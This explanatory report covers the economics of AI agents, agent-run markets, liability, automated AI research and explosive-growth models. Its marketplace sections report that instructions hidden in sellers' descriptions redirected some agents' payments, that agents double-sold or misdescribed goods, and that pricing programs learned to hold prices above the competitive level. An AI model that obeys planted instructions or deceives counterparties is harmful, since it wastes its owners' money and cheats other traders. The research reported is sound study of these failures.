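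Hadfield and Koh point out that these limits seem to apply more to people than to AI. Agents can pass on information almost instantly, and developers can try to design them not to shirk. Each agent's work also produces data that could improve all the others, which would favour firms that are already large. In one model they discuss, which Koh helped develop, an economy of many specialist firms suddenly turns into one of a few giant firms working across many industries once the cost of keeping unrelated skills in one firm falls far enough.

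But agents also make it cheaper to deal with outsiders. If an agent can find a supplier, agree terms and check the invoice for almost nothing, the plant-sensor company has little reason to own a factory. Whether firms grow or shrink depends on which cost falls faster, and nobody knows that yet. Patel expects much larger firms, though he thinks they would still need profit and loss as an outside test. He also concedes in a footnote that even if an AI chief executive knew everything about a company, its shareholders would know almost nothing about it.

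Contracts would change as well. No contract covers every case, so people rely on shared norms and the prospect of future business to fill the gaps. A supplier that delivers late apologises and gives a discount because it wants the next order. An AI agent trained to maximise a narrow measure, such as the number of customers served, may have no reason to maintain goodwill. More formal contracts could help. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2022 experiment in which AI agents cooperated better once they could make binding agreements with each other.

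In consumer markets, shopping agents could compare far more offers than people do, which should push prices down. The agents will sometimes misunderstand what their owners want, but this does little to distort market prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are random and independent. But if millions of agents favour the same shop, prices stop reflecting what people want. In repeated simulations, sellers' pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and Hadfield and Koh cite evidence of the same effect at German petrol stations after 2017.

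### Agents that trade with agents

Researchers have begun to build small markets in which AI agents both buy and sell. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant with a certain dish and outdoor seating. It searches, questions the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays. The score is the value of the order minus the price, and an order that misses any requirement has no value. For example, the simulation assigns a value of $20 to a suitable meal that usually costs $10. Buying that meal for $9 scores 11, or minus 9 if the restaurant has no outdoor seating.

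When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total score. With ordinary keyword search they did worse, though still better than a buyer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 cut the total score by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to use little reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

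The most worrying result is that every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. In such a market, the plant-sensor company should spend money on faster replies before better batteries. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may compare more offers before choosing, but switching to another developer's model would not have fixed this fault.

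Some sellers in the simulation also cheated by inventing awards or hiding instructions in their descriptions for customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these tricks almost completely, but hidden instructions often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the cheating seller.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, the employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then haggled for a week on the office messaging system without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one its buyer already owned. The employees then swapped the goods. The deals' average rating was about 4 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

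Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, though only one run counted. In two runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

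People barely noticed the gap between Opus's deals and Haiku's, rating their fairness at 4.05 and 4.06 respectively. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. These were colleagues trading things they mostly wanted to get rid of, but if the pattern holds in commercial markets, a customer with a cheap agent could overpay for years without complaining.

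Strangers with something to gain behave less nicely than colleagues. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated such strangers in three second-hand markets, each with 100 agents, for 30 simulated days. They then put one of five models in charge of 20 of the agents for another week. They told the agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully, but all five models sometimes tried to promise one item to several buyers. Adding sales targets and deadlines raised the number of such attempts from 71 to 107.

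In another version, the instructions told the 20 agents to exploit other traders. The share of agreed sales that went through with a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15% to 33%. It reached 55% for GPT-5.4 but only 16% for GPT-5.5. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from selling goods they never had.

That profit almost disappeared when Wang and colleagues recalculated the results assuming that buyers who inspected an item would spot the problem and refuse it. Earnings were then $17.65 with ordinary instructions and $18.18 with the instruction to cheat. Unlike ordinary shop software, the simulated platform also didn't reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer. Much of the bad behaviour therefore looks preventable with familiar safeguards, if they are installed.

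All these markets were set up for the agents in advance. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether agents would start to trade without being told to. Six agents used up energy each day and could earn more by solving a few cybersecurity tasks. In a version with no tasks, they talked and voted but gave each other nothing. Across 12 versions with scarce paid work, they made 86 transfers, including loans, and many of these kept an agent from running out of energy. In half of these versions, the agents' elected leader could assign the work. These leaders gave themselves more of it, but work went unassigned on fewer days.

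### Agents that shop for people

Consumer agents that can spend money went on sale in autumn 2026. Meta released Muse in the US and Canada on 8 September, with a free version and plans at $20 and $100 a month. By late October more than 10 million people had used it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said demand was so high that he had to get Stripe to raise credit limits (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, which gives it a financial interest in which shops Muse chooses.

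OpenAI launched Dots three weeks after Muse, at first only for subscribers paying $100 a month or more. It opened them to its $20 plan in December. US subscribers on that plan can let a Dot buy things through ChatGPT's Wallet, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. Users can watch a Dot work and stop it.

Neither product shops fully independently. Muse asks before it makes a purchase or sends an email, and OpenAI uses permissions and automatic review to limit what Dots can do. Shops can also refuse to deal with agents, and Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*. Inc. Russia reported that Zuckerberg also wants shoppers to deal with companies' own AI representatives. Muse would then be buying from those representatives in a market much like the one Microsoft simulated, but with real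 money.

### Who answers when an agent errs

The best-known ruling so far concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline gave no such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

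Air Canada argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that customers had no duty to check one against the other. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it follows the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for what its machines tell customers.

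Responsibility is harder to assign when AI agents sign contracts. Hadfield and Koh note that the law usually binds people to their human agents' actions only when the agents stay within the authority they were given, and that few legal systems hold anyone liable for acts they could not foresee or control. An instruction such as "make $1 million" leaves the limits of an AI agent's authority very unclear.

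Proving what an agent agreed to, and why, is a practical difficulty. If a shopping agent accepts a no-returns clause that its owner never saw, the payment record shows the purchase but not why the agent accepted the clause. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that the only record of the terms displayed at that moment is the agent's own. The shop has no particular reason to trust that record.

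A company without staff would still have people who could be made to answer in court. Delaware, where many large US companies register, requires every director of a corporation to be human. The plant-sensor company could run for months without an employee, but if one of its batteries started a fire, the claim would be against the company, and its directors would have to explain who had been supervising the agents.

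## What happens if AI research itself is automated?

If AI systems take over the work of building better ones, AI progress will probably speed up, because every improvement in the systems also makes them better researchers. In the extreme case, called an *intelligence explosion*, years of AI progress would happen in months or less. AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, and at Anthropic the pace of progress has roughly doubled in a year. But the companies kept adding chips and money during that time, and nobody has shown that progress would keep accelerating with better software alone.

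### Why this work may go early

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent treatment of this question. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because nearly all the research happens on computers, many results have a clear score, and an AI company knows its own workflows better than anyone else's. An agent that changes a training program can often see within hours whether the change helped, while the maker of the plant sensor has to wait weeks for its soil test.

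Automating AI research would affect every other sector, because the improved agents would be better accountants, programmers and buyers, as well as better researchers for the next round of improvements.

The new workforce could also be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be ten times too high or too low. They also assume that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. To use all its capacity this way, OpenAI would have to stop serving customers.

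### What the companies report

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how far AI is building the next version of itself. The share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Claude takes part in more than 90% of the work in some way, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). This means that Claude helps but does not lead in roughly two thirds of the work. Anthropic also said that Claude is not yet fully autonomous in any of the research tasks it examined, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported.

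If AI does 26% of the research work, it doesn't necessarily produce 26% of the progress. People probably hand over routine tasks first, and a few good decisions about what to build may matter more than hundreds of those tasks.

AI systems' share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This figure is even harder to translate into progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate how much faster research had become from an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. A comment on Kwa's post explains one difficulty. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, then even if coding took no time, the researcher could complete only twice as many projects, with twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests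 that much of the new code is code nobody would have bothered to write before.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, which includes deciding what to try. Agents are improving at research decisions too. In one internal experiment, Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People may have been most likely to choose badly at these points, so the figures don't show how Claude would do over a whole project.

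In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent running) for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. The ratio measures running time, so eight hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent finding a bug.

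OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed. In the preceding six months, when the agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours, a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the cases.

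Success rates then rose quickly, as OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, showed. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own doubled from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and rose from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* noted that work that appears finished can also contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

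People still supply most of the main ideas. According to iXBT's Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's specialists in safety and post-training credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Post-training turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Specialists in pretraining, the stage before it, had developed some solutions jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another believed they were still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

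### Has progress become faster?

More agents and more code don't necessarily speed up progress, so METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic investigating whether progress had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers, and saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop it.

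Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The result still surprised people who had studied the question closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also points out that the acceleration is much harder to see in Anthropic's public models alone.

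Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such answers deserve little weight. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Researchers also disagree about how much more productive people would have to be to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's estimate implies roughly 40 times, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that five times would be enough. If the first estimate is right, AI assistance would have to improve enormously to explain what METR saw. If the second is right, the staff's answers could be far too high and still fit METR's observations.

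Other evidence points to a smaller effect, or to other causes. OpenAI's internal version of the same kind of index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% faster, though the two series differ. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Both this finding and METR's can be right if the extra money went on experiments, data and staff, since METR ruled out only training compute.

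A new technique can also speed up progress without automation. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when agents could do very little research. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

*Pretraining loss* is a measure that does not rely on benchmarks. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often express the loss as perplexity. A perplexity of four means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely continuations. In November OpenAI published its loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years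 later, but a very large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came mostly from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own falling curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The loss figures are good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI has sped up, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research.

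### The feedback loop

The argument for an intelligence explosion is that better AI systems make a larger and more capable research workforce, which then builds still better systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) distinguishes an initial jump in the speed of progress from continued acceleration. The jump occurs when AI systems can do all AI research, because the workforce suddenly becomes much larger. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

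Economists summarise this balance with the *returns to research effort*, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort doubles efficiency twice, so the software can do the same work with a quarter of the compute. If r is 0.5, research effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double once.

Chan and colleagues start from the equation dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software quality and E is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps at any one time, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, labour grows in proportion to software quality. Replacing E with a multiple of A makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

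In the simplest case λ equals 1, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The next table starts with a six-month doubling, which is Forethought's estimate for recent software progress. (Forethought split the difference between about eight months for training efficiency and about four for the cost of running models.)

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Total |
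|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 months |
| 1 | The same | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 24 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 6, 4.3, 3.1, 2.2, 1.6 | 17 months |

In every row, five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. With r at 0.7, this takes about five years, and progress slows down along the way. With r at 1.9, it takes less than a year and a half, and by the end progress is nearly four times as fast as at the start. The table leaves out the initial jump in the workforce, which would shorten all these times.

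If the r = 1.9 row continued, the doublings would shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 21 months. This is impossible, so the formula must fail before then. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates here. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical limits.

The best available estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which uses historical data from three areas of AI research. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is very large. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three areas the data are compatible with a loop that fades out.

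Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the names on published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields and at companies that publish little. Compute also grew quickly during the period they studied, and some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains only with a lot of compute. Progress that depended on more chips can therefore be attributed to researchers, which makes r look too high. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining and count many mediocre researchers as equal to a few brilliant ones. Correcting for either could raise r.

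Chan and colleagues average the three areas and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But a λ of 1.40 is oddly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. Growing compute is a likely reason for the high λ. With λ set to 1 and the same r, a tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

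### What could slow the loop

Diminishing returns have slowed many other fields. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip progress continued because research effort grew. An AI workforce that improves itself could expand far faster than any human profession, and r is meant to estimate whether that would be enough to offset diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues discuss three other frictions, which the simple formula leaves out.

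Compute is probably the most serious constraint. Researchers need it to test ideas, and small tests aren't always enough, because an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 experiments, each using 1% as much as its largest training run. Software that makes its chips twice as productive helps the experiments and the largest run equally, so the company can still run only 100 experiments of the same relative size, and millions of extra AI researchers would have to share them.

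Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Chan and colleagues conclude from their work that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and a huge AI workforce might get much better at this.

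OpenAI asked 101 employees how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of their team's staff. The median answers were 30% of the compute and 40% of the staff.

Data can also run short. The supply of internet text may grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of AI progress. In mathematics, programming and much of AI research, models can learn from their own attempts because a program can check the answers. Biology often needs slow and expensive experiments, so rapid automated AI research might produce systems that are very good at AI research but much less reliable at medicine.

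Tasks that are hard to automate set another limit. Suppose agents do the first 90 days of a 100-day project 100 times faster, but people still need ten days for the rest. The project then takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times faster. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

Such tasks need not stop an explosion if automation keeps reaching them quickly enough. Tom Davidson and colleagues modelled both hardware and software research in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (July 2026), and found that automating both fast enough could in principle produce runaway growth despite bottlenecks. But Chan and colleagues say there are no good data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they would hold back the rest.

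Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the table's row for r = 1.9, the fourth doubling takes only 2.2 months, so by then a new model could not finish training before the next doubling was due. Each new generation could still bring a larger improvement, but the generations would not arrive any faster. Ord's *The dynamics of intelligence explosions* (2026) examines how the time between rounds of research affects an explosion. Companies could partly avoid the delay by improving an existing model after its main training or finding ways to train new ones faster, though nobody knows how much either could help.

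Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains at AI companies are still too small for the loop to sustain itself, but that newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold. They draw on *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026) by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which defines that threshold as the point where AI progress can accelerate without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Better estimates would require data on how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, but they mostly keep this data private. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

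### The case against an imminent explosion

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters have relied too heavily on benchmarks. Many of their forecasts use METR's *time horizon*, the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. By this measure, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about four hours at 80% reliability in early 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real work inside AI companies is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

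Naam calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate the real-world horizon by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Some gap was expected, because METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. The gap also matters less if progress is exponential, since even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. But Naam adds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, so the gap is widening.

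This is a strong objection to the claim that agents can already do week-long research projects alone, but a weaker one to the claim that they speed up research. A researcher who can check results easily may happily use an agent that succeeds half the time, and at that standard OpenAI's figures imply a horizon of around two hours. METR also attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI while people were still directing the work.

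The real-world horizon may also have grown slowly because the tasks changed. OpenAI warns that its researchers may give agents different tasks as the models improve. If the tasks get harder each month, success rates will rise more slowly than the agents' abilities. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks with each new model would show how much of Naam's gap comes from the change in tasks.

### Research first, or everything at once?

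Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu doubt that automated research deserves so much attention. They expect more from broad automation, in which AI takes over ordinary work across the economy. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, they compared the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Machines did become far more powerful, but transport, finance, law and farming changed too, and each change depended on the others. Erdil and Besiroglu have a commercial interest in this view because they co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work across the economy.

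The argument that automating AI research would not be enough to speed it up dramatically is strongest where that research depends on the outside world. AI progress has so far come with huge increases in compute, and more compute requires chip factories, power stations and construction workers. If software researchers cannot make up for a shortage of chips, AI would have to automate much of that physical work before research could become dramatically faster. Broad automation would also raise output directly, without waiting for new inventions.

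Chan and colleagues give two reasons to watch software first. A company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while a chip factory takes years to build. They also think AI systems are improving especially quickly at this kind of work. In their view, a few companies could have vastly better AI before most of the economy had changed much, and the rest of the economy would then have to adapt to its sudden arrival.

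The dispute is largely about how well extra thought can replace extra compute. An AI company could test this on a small scale by giving similar research teams different numbers of agents but the same budget for experiments, then comparing how much each team improved a model. If the teams with ten times as many agents did little better, Erdil and Besiroglu would have the stronger case.

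## How fast would output grow, and what would happen to wages?

How fast output could grow depends mainly on whether people still have to do some of the essential work. Better AI research alone would not produce more houses, meals or machines. If people are still needed, output could rise a great deal, but their share of the work would limit growth. If machines can do everything, including building more machines, output could double every few years or perhaps every few months. Wages depend on the same condition, because human work is worth a lot only while machines can't do it cheaply.

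### When some tasks still need people

In an economy that needs many equally important tasks, doing more of one may be a poor replacement for doing less of another. A bakery that is short of ovens gains little by buying more flour. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5, the ratio changes by only half a per cent.

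At that value, free machine labour in half of all tasks would only double output, and in 90% of tasks it would multiply output by ten. Output behaves like average speed on a journey with stages of equal length, where each stage stands for a task. If half the stages take no time, the journey takes half as long and the average speed doubles, but it can't rise further until the remaining stages get faster. The remaining tasks are *bottleneck tasks*, which limit output however cheap the others become.

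The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti call these tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). In their general formula, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is the share of spending on the tasks that become free and σ is the elasticity.

This formula leaves everyone in their old task, even if they are no longer needed there. The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised September 2025) uses a model in which those people move to the remaining tasks. The two approaches give very different results. The table shows how many times output multiplies if people do all the tasks at the start.

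| Tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.5, people stay put | Elasticity 0.5, people move | Elasticity 0.3, people stay put | Elasticity 0.3, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, relies on this kind of movement to argue that bottlenecks matter less than economists think. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if people must still do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

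That assumes people can do the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A laid-off tax lawyer might learn one of these jobs in a few years, or might never learn one. The actual outcome would probably fall between the columns, and closer to "stay put" the faster the change comes. In every column, though, output stays finite as long as any essential task needs people.

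### How much the weak links hold back

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity at 0.3 for most of their work. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 2%. They put cognitive work at a third of the economy, and if AI did all of it with infinite productivity, output would rise by 18%. That gain would be 50% if the elasticity were 0.5, and output would more than triple if it were 0.75.

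They then simulated the future with a fuller model, in which workers move, machines keep improving and automation speeds up research. They based the model on US history since 1950. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs over that time. Most growth came from moving tasks from people to the faster-improving machines. Without any new automation after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

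If AI continues this pattern, incomes in 2060 will be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant, and growth will reach just 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks must always stay with people. (No real economy could do that, so the model must fail at some earlier point.)

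These two futures differ mainly in how much faster machines improve than people. The gap is 3.6 points a year in the slow case and 9.5 in the fast one, and we can't tell from history which fits AI better. The historical estimate is also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

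*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era but to have a modest effect on growth in the medium term. Jones adds that although weak links delay AI's benefits, they could bring its dangers sooner, because someone who uses AI to break one link, such as the financial system, can damage everything that depends on it.

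Checking AI systems' work could be one of the hardest bottlenecks to remove. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification limits growth more than the cost of automation does.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, made the best-known low forecast. That year he estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or about 1% in total. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices of data and arrived at 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over ten years.

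Binder objects that the 1% figure essentially assumes AI would stay at its 2023 level for ten years. AI has already improved beyond that level, as the rise in GDPval scores shows.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed signs that an economy was approaching explosive growth, such as a rising growth rate and a surge in computing's share of capital. He did not find them in 2021, and Trammell and Korinek report that data up to 2025 don't show them either. They also point out that if automated research sets off a sudden change, there might be very little warning in economic statistics. This also means that ordinary statistics can't do much to confirm the theory of explosive growth in advance.

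### When machines build machines

Today, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. Under full automation, production no longer needs people, so the economy can expand every input it uses. Suppose each unit of capital, meaning factories, robots, chips and so on, produces 0.5 units of output a year, owners reinvest 60% of that output, and 10% of the capital wears out each year. Each unit of capital then adds 0.3 units and loses 0.1, so the economy grows by 20% a year and doubles in just under four years.

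Growth in this example depends heavily on reinvestment. Today's economy reinvests about a fifth of its output. At that rate, the machine economy would add 0.1 units of capital a year for each unit it had and lose the same amount, so it would not grow. If better machines raised output to one unit a year for each unit of capital, and owners still reinvested 60%, the economy would grow 50% a year.

Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production greatly raises growth under almost any standard assumptions, even if technology doesn't improve. If machines also keep getting better, growth keeps accelerating. The effect of automating research alone is less certain and depends on the returns to research effort.

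Automation also has to be financed from savings. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) examine when it could finance itself. Until income from machines generates enough savings to fund further automation, some of the money has to come from workers, whose pay automation may be reducing. Automating too quickly could therefore reduce the savings it depends on. Their model describes the conditions under which automation becomes self-financing but does not predict when an economy would meet them.

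### How fast could machines copy themselves?

Binder tried to replace invented numbers like those above with real ones. The US government's 2017 *input-output tables* record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Binder used them to calculate how fast an economy could copy all its equipment if robots did the work and nearly all output went into growth. The economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half of the output went to other uses, it would double every 20 months.

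The robots themselves add little to the cost. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

An economy that started from today's factories would take several years to double the first time, because it would have few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Binder thinks prices of physical goods would rise during this boom and factories might even hire more people for a while.

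The independent researcher Carl Shulman expects still faster growth. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he argued that a machine economy could eventually double every few months. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people can do.) He said a $30,000 chip has roughly the computing power of a human brain, so if good enough software let it earn $100 an hour, it would pay for itself in 300 hours. In sunny deserts, the best solar panels already generate as much energy as it took to make them in about eight months, and he thinks better technology could cut the doubling time for energy to about a month.

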